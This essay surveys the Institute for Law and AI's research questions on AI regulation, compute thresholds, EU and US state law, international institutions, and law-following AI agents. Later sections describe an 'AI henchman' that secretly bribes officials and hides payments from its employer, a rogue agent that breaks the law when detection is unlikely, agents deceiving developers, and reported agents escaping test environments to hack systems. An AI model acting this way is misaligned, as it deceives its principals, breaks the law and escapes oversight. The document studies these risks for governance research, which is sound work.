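Hattingh proposed that developers should not be able to withhold a secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to challenge their redactions. He wanted legislators to act early because, if AI laws protect every secret now, developers may later argue that they relied on that protection. He based this concern on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency pesticide data under a promise of secrecy. The Supreme Court held that publishing those data would take Monsanto's property, but that the agency could publish data the company submitted after the promise had ended.

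xAI made a similar claim against AB 2013, which has no exception for trade secrets. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh doubts that it will succeed. A company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries.

### Rules that can keep up with the technology

LawAI's new American topics in 2024 were largely about the speed of regulation. One was "anticipatory regulation," which covered the lessons of earlier attempts to regulate a technology during its development. Another was "adaptive regulation," which covered how agencies can revise rules quickly and accurately.

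Export controls on supercomputers show why this matters. In the 1990s the American government defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*. To amend a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which takes months or years. Congress can shorten the process by statute, and agencies can skip parts of it for good cause.

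By 2025 LawAI's workstream on institutions and procedures combined adaptive regulation with the older question about agency powers. In it, LawAI asks which powers regulators have to make rules, gather information and enforce the law, and which new ones they need. LawAI now calls the general approach "radical optionality", the subject of a July 2026 article listed on AI Frontiers' *Charlie Bullock* page. Under this approach, governments would build the capacity to regulate advanced AI competently before they know exactly which rules they will want. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it requires flexible grants of power, which the major questions doctrine makes hardest to defend.

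LawAI's published questions for its 2025 workstreams don't include the 2024 question about making companies keep the ability to patch or shut down their models. A related question, how to regulate highly capable models that need little computing power, led more clearly into the workstream on law and compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run models). In that workstream, LawAI asks what role compute thresholds can play and how to measure compute in ways developers can't easily evade.

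A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, such as the 10²⁶ in the 2023 executive order. Developers can estimate this number before training, so they know early whether the rule will apply. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is only a rough guide to danger. California's legislators tried to address this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's May draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version dropped that test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so it would not have covered a powerful model that cost less to train.

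### The research list of July 2025

The case for thresholds has since weakened. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, explain that after GPT-4 many people proposed "approval regulation", which would require developers to get permission before releasing a model trained with a large amount of compute. The idea depended on the assumptions that only huge training runs produced the best models and that those runs took place in a few large data centres that officials could watch.

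Reasoning models undermine the first assumption. They work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can gain capability by using more compute at that stage, without a larger initial training run. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in capability. Decentralised training undermines the second assumption, because a developer can split one training run across many smaller sites. The total number of operations may still exceed the threshold, but officials would find it harder to notice.

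O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether approval rules could work even if the state can't physically stop developers from ignoring them. Most people get a licence before they drive, hunt or practise law, although the state can't physically stop them from doing these things without one. The comparison is useful when thinking about developers with a business to protect. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risks, because driver licensing can work despite thousands of offenders, while a single unlicensed model might cause a disaster.

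The same list also covers models that a company uses internally before release. Most proposed rules apply at release, so the imagined order could miss a model that its developer kept in-house for a year. Product liability has a similar gap. LawAI asks how officials would identify the right companies, how the Fourth Amendment limits inspections, and how to keep inspections from exposing secrets to spies.

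Its questions about AI developed by governments go further beyond current law. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Rules written for private companies might not fit such a programme, and the threat of lawsuits would be weak. LawAI asks which existing checks would apply, and whether it matters if the programme is military or civilian, or if contractors do the work. (Other parts of the list concern the automation of legal work.)

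These themes came from the workstreams document that LawAI tells applicants to consult, not from a call. Applicants for 2026 may well have read them.

### EU law

In 2024 LawAI asked what role the EU's AI Act could play and how it interacts with the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before the science of a danger is settled. The EU treaty states that principle in its article on environmental policy, so applying it to AI needed some argument. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, after the call. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high capabilities that bring extra duties. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below that number, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. This power addresses the question about low-compute models better than either American threshold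 did.

For 2025, LawAI sought several fellows to work on EU AI law and the Act, but its call listed no specific questions. One of that year's fellows said "the review process in the commentary" improved their writing, so at least some of the work probably contributed to LawAI's legal commentary on the Act. The 2027 call lists the most capable models, enforcement, and national approaches, with a current focus on Germany. That focus is probably connected to the German government's decision in June 2026 to establish an AI Security Institute, which LawAI has analysed. Neither call mentions the precautionary principle.

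### The law in December 2026

American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

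These laws make the question about federal agencies' existing powers less urgent. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine concern federal agencies and federal statutes, so a state legislature avoids both by writing the duties into its own law, though the First Amendment still applies. Compared with a summary of training data, an assessment of catastrophic risk under SB 53 looks more like the judgements that the Ninth Circuit disliked, so California could win the xAI case and still have trouble defending SB 53.

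Hattingh considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act less vulnerable than AB 2013 to property claims because they exempt trade secrets, but he had earlier criticised that exemption as a weakness. Audits may not fix this weakness. Writing about the earlier Illinois bill, he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge what the developer had removed.

Both state laws also keep the compute threshold. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they would not cover a highly capable model that needed fewer. New York's revenue test excludes small companies that train models above the threshold. SB 53 begins to address LawAI's question about internal use by requiring large developers to send summaries of their own risk assessments to the state, but this still relies on the companies' judgement.

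Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The remaining questions are about using these powers. LawAI notes that the EU's AI Office runs on less than the €190 million that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If so, much of what LawAI asked about internal use would remain unanswered.

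The state laws could still be overridden. In 2025 Congress considered putting a moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, and LawAI advised that the moratorium raised problems under the Senate's rules for such bills. The Senate removed the moratorium. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) recounts that Republicans tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill that November. President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws.

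In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) in exchange for audits of the leading laboratories twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Such a statute could supply the clear authorization that the Supreme Court demands. But according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September Congress seemed unlikely to act before the November elections on anything but electricity costs. For early access to new models, the federal government relies on another executive order, described by the law firm Haug Partners, under which developers can voluntarily show it their most capable models for 30 days before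 release.

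## What did the calls ask about international institutions and AI that obeys the law?

A country can regulate its own AI developers well and still be harmed by an AI disaster that starts abroad. In 2023 the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) asked for research on how to design a new international organisation for AI, "similar to the IAEA or CERN". In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) repeated the question without naming an existing organisation as an example, and also asked what role and function the new organisation should prioritise.

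The 2025 call for the Legal Frontiers track listed international regulatory institutions alongside "AI Agents and the Rule of Law", and LawAI kept both topics for its first winter fellowship. The 2027 call lists law-following AI and automated governance instead. Fellows can still propose research on international institutions, which LawAI continues to study. Its research page still lists the workstream, and senior researcher Dr Matthijs M. Maas specialises in the design of international AI institutions, according to his LawAI page.

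### Inspectors or a shared laboratory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one of the two bodies in the 2023 question, sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons, a system known as safeguards. The other, CERN, is a European particle physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for its research. An AI body modeled on the IAEA would inspect laboratories run by others, while one modeled on CERN would do research itself.

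States would have to tell an inspectorate where their large data centres are, let its experts in, and accept that a visit might reveal commercial or military secrets. A joint laboratory would need money, chips, researchers and an agreement on who controls the finished model. It would do little for safety if its members kept competing to build their own models. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, but the same rule would be reckless for a laboratory whose model could help someone design a pathogen.

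*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the two models. It proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and that countries without certified rules lose the right to import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would then carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies.

LawAI's 2023 review of proposed AI institutions treated enforcement bodies and joint research as separate models. Its researchers have also worked on framework conventions, treaties in which states agree on general principles first and settle the details in later protocols. States would find such a treaty easier to sign than an inspection treaty, but it would restrain them little until the protocols existed.

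### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) answers the question about role and function more specifically. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also rely mainly on export controls on AI chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

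O'Keefe thinks states are too protective of their sovereignty to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation, much closer to the IAEA than to CERN, would therefore write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess one another, and the most powerful states would add their own intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips.

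O'Keefe acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. It works best if private companies build most frontier AI, because a government has less reason to be strict with its own military project. Benefit-sharing could backfire if a country took chips or model weights and then left. Inspectors would also have a harder job than IAEA inspectors do, since AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

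The threat of expulsion depends on who controls the hardware. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, but China was trying to build an independent one. If it succeeds, the threat will do little to deter China or any country that can buy Chinese chips.

### Which countries' laws matter

In 2023, LPP asked how different jurisdictions influence the development and spread of transformative AI. In 2024, LawAI asked more practical questions about which jurisdictions are most likely to influence safe development, and which opportunities people were neglecting relative to the importance of law in each jurisdiction. The question about neglect implies that a fellow might do more good by studying a moderately important country that nobody has studied than by writing another paper about US federal law.

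*Chips for Peace* points to some candidates. Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and Japan and South Korea hold other essential technology. LawAI's winter call encouraged applications from all jurisdictions, but under the 2027 call it will consider people without expertise in American, EU or British law only in exceptional cases. This focus is sensible because the leading companies and several of the main regulators are in those places, but it leaves out Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, where the 2024 question about neglected opportunities seems most useful.

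### An agent that won't pay a bribe

Suppose a construction company tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself, to win a government contract. The agent studies the competition and finds that the surest way to win is to bribe the official who will choose the winner. It has no instructions about bribery.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of building an AI agent that could make a payment to help its employer win a contract. An "AI henchman" would weigh the value of the contract against the risk to its employer of getting caught, and pay if the contract seemed worth the risk. It might hide the payment from the company, whose directors could then truthfully deny knowing about it. A law-following agent would recognise that the payment is probably illegal, rule it out, and continue preparing an honest bid. If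 a director ordered it to pay, it would refuse that order but stay loyal in everything else.

Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues rely on language models to read statutes and judgments themselves. Models have quickly become better at this. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The workshop brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge, and two of that summer's fellows, Julius Hattingh and Henry Thompson, helped write the proceedings.

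Legislatures would make the requirement binding, and could place the duty on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. The article's firmest recommendation is that agents should have to pass a test of lawfulness before anyone deploys them in government work with a high potential for abuse, such as policing, prisons and the military. Its proposal for private companies is much more tentative. One milder option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow, and how reliably the agents do so.

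Holding the construction company liable would also discourage bribery, but liability applies only after the event and only if someone discovers the payment. Sometimes there is also nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* describes a vindictive warden who forges a doctor's note to stop the daily medicine a prisoner needs to keep his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the statute doesn't apply, because the agent isn't a "person". The prisoner then gets nothing, because the medical staff were deceived and the state has immunity. Participants at the workshop disagreed about how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains officials.

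The proposal also requires a change in legal theory. The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. Some workshop participants feared that this would distract from the developer. Others thought it didn't go far enough, because a fair hearing about whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal. The proceedings accept the second point. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks to Spanish law for precedents for legal actors that are not full persons.

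### Can an agent follow a law that is unclear or unjust?

Outright bribery is an easy case for an AI agent, but the law on hospitality, such as taking an official to an expensive dinner, is often vague. A clever agent might convince itself of an eccentric reading. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the agent could predict what a court would decide. It would have to predict honestly, ignoring any chance of hiding the evidence or bribing the judge. This would settle many ordinary cases, but it wouldn't help with rules that bind the executive branch and seldom reach a court, which are especially important for an agent working in government.

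Bribery also requires intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. According to the article, a court could infer intent from the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning, much as courts infer a person's intent from outward evidence, or a legislature could write offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element. In a poll at the workshop, participants split evenly on whether the law should look for a real inner state in humans or for the interpretation that best explains their behaviour. For AI systems, most chose some version of the interpretive approach.

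It is harder to decide what a law-following agent should do when laws conflict. Suppose the construction company bids abroad, and one country's investigators demand records that another country's privacy law forbids it to hand over. The article ranks central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law above niche rules, which doesn't help if both laws are important. It is more helpful on disputes within one legal system, for which it suggests panels of judges drawn at random from around the country, because a single district judge who could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the United States would have extraordinary power.

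An agent that rigorously obeyed the law would also obey unjust laws, so under a dictatorship it would report dissidents. O'Keefe and colleagues defend using law mainly on the grounds that, if agents need constraints beyond their owners' wishes, democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source than the values of a few AI companies. That argument is persuasive in a democracy but doesn't help the dissident, and they leave the problem of autocracies for future research. They do allow other constraints alongside the law, so a developer could build an agent that also refuses to take part in persecution, but the developer would then be choosing the agent's values again.

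Even good laws can become oppressive if agents enforce them perfectly. In the workshop's example, European regulators enforce the EU's data protection rules selectively, so automatic compliance could make some of those rules stricter in practice than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks, partly because legal systems need a little disobedience to develop, though nobody has yet said how much.

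The most serious difficulty is checking that an agent actually follows the law. A test before deployment is useful only if it predicts how the agent will behave afterwards. The article argues that current training methods often fail and that capable agents may deceive their developers. The workshop raised further problems with the tests: questions leak into training data, legal answers vary by country, and the quality of a brief is partly a matter of taste. Some of the article's other ideas would add a second barrier, such as chips that block uncertified agents or a rule that an official act by an untested agent has no legal effect, but both depend on someone being able to certify agents correctly.

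### What if sanctions are enough?

Henry Thompson's model of rogue agents, summarised in LawAI's annual report, leads to the more optimistic conclusion that budgets and government sanctions may be enough to control such agents.

For example, suppose the agent bidding for the construction contract secretly wants money to build as many useless radio masts as possible. A bribe would bring in an extra $1 million, but there is a 10% chance that the authorities will catch the agent and take $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the agent bids honestly, and an observer couldn't tell it from a well-meaning one. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, the expected loss is only $200,000, and the agent pays the bribe.

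This reasoning assumes that the agent has to earn its resources, because a budget doesn't restrain an agent that can steal or print money. It also assumes that the agent owns or wants something the authorities can take away, that they catch it often enough, and that it is too weak to resist them. Some workshop participants favoured giving AI agents property rights, which would help with the second assumption because an agent that could lawfully own and trade things would have more to lose from a conflict with humans.

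Thompson's agent is, in effect, an AI henchman working for itself, and it obeys the law only while doing so benefits it. His results suggest that technical alignment (building agents with the right aims) and institutional alignment (restraining them from outside) are substitutes, so good policing could make up for imperfect engineering. That seems right for agents about as capable as the people policing them. Much more capable agents could hide their crimes better, so sanctions would be less effective, and the engineering would also be harder.

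### Agents that keep treaties

Law-following AI might also help with the international problem. O'Keefe argued in a 2022 post, part of an earlier series also called *Law-Following AI*, that lawless AI agents undermine stabilising agreements. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) develop this connection, proposing that states build agents that obey instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty.

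For example, two rival states might promise not to attack each other's power grids. Under an ordinary treaty, each would want to monitor the other's cyber forces closely, but neither would allow it because monitoring would expose its secrets. If both used treaty-following agents, an agent ordered to attack the other's grid would refuse. Each state could then rely on the design of the other's agents and would need to monitor their actions less.

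This proposal is a smaller legal change than law-following AI because the agent itself would owe no legal duties. Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to hold the state responsible for what its agents do. The agents could interpret the treaty under the usual international rules, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal.

Under the proposal, a state would still need inspections to confirm that its rival's agents follow the treaty and that the rival has no hidden agents doing what the treaty forbids. This might be easier than watching every operation, but it would still be a job for a body like the IAEA.

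Some treaties would also be very hard for an agent to apply. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, and lawyers have long doubted that anyone can calculate this. The workshop considered both a weapon with loose standards, which would kill civilians, and one that was too cautious, which might not attack a lawful target and so leave its own side's soldiers exposed. A ban on attacking power grids is a better rule to start with.

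### AI lawyers, loopholes and automated governance

An AI agent that can't bribe an official will look for a legal alternative that works nearly as well, such as donating to the official's favourite charity. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that the more strictly agents obey the law, the more reason they have to search for gaps in it. In July 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues asked how governments could close such gaps quickly, since AI may find and exploit them faster than people do, and legislatures are slow, often on purpose. A procedure fast enough to keep up could also remove the debate and vetoes that protect citizens from bad laws, so the research question is how much faster lawmaking can become within constitutional limits.

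AI lawyers might help by spotting gaps and drafting amendments. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term for systems that do legal work of any kind, including judging and drafting legislation. They ask which of these jobs should never be automated, and suggest that the judges on a country's highest court should remain human. Cheap AI lawyers could help a tenant fight an eviction or a citizen resist an abusive official, but rules about who may practise law could prevent this. AI lawyers could also bring so many new claims that courts slow down or start using AI to cope.

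*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a possible future in which AI agents are bound by law in practice, use contracts and courts to get things done, and help to write and enforce the rules, including those that govern them. Kolt, a LawAI research affiliate, hopes that humans and agents will reshape the law together in a way that preserves human control.

LawAI doesn't define "automated governance" in its 2027 call, but the July 2025 questions on "AI-enabled governance" give a good idea of what it means. Governments need to adopt AI quickly to do their work well, but also carefully, because an unreliable or misused system could do great damage inside a tax office or an army. The most valuable policies would make adoption both faster and safer. O'Keefe and colleagues also want research on measures that reduce the risks without slowing adoption much, or speed up adoption without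 adding much risk.

Research on AI that obeys the law also covers the balance of power within a government. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, argued in November 2025 that AI could remove the human limits on presidential power. A president with obedient AI agents would no longer depend on thousands of officials who may delay, object or resign. Law-following agents would restore part of the check those officials provide, but under current practice the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require the government's agents to refuse an order that the president has declared legal.
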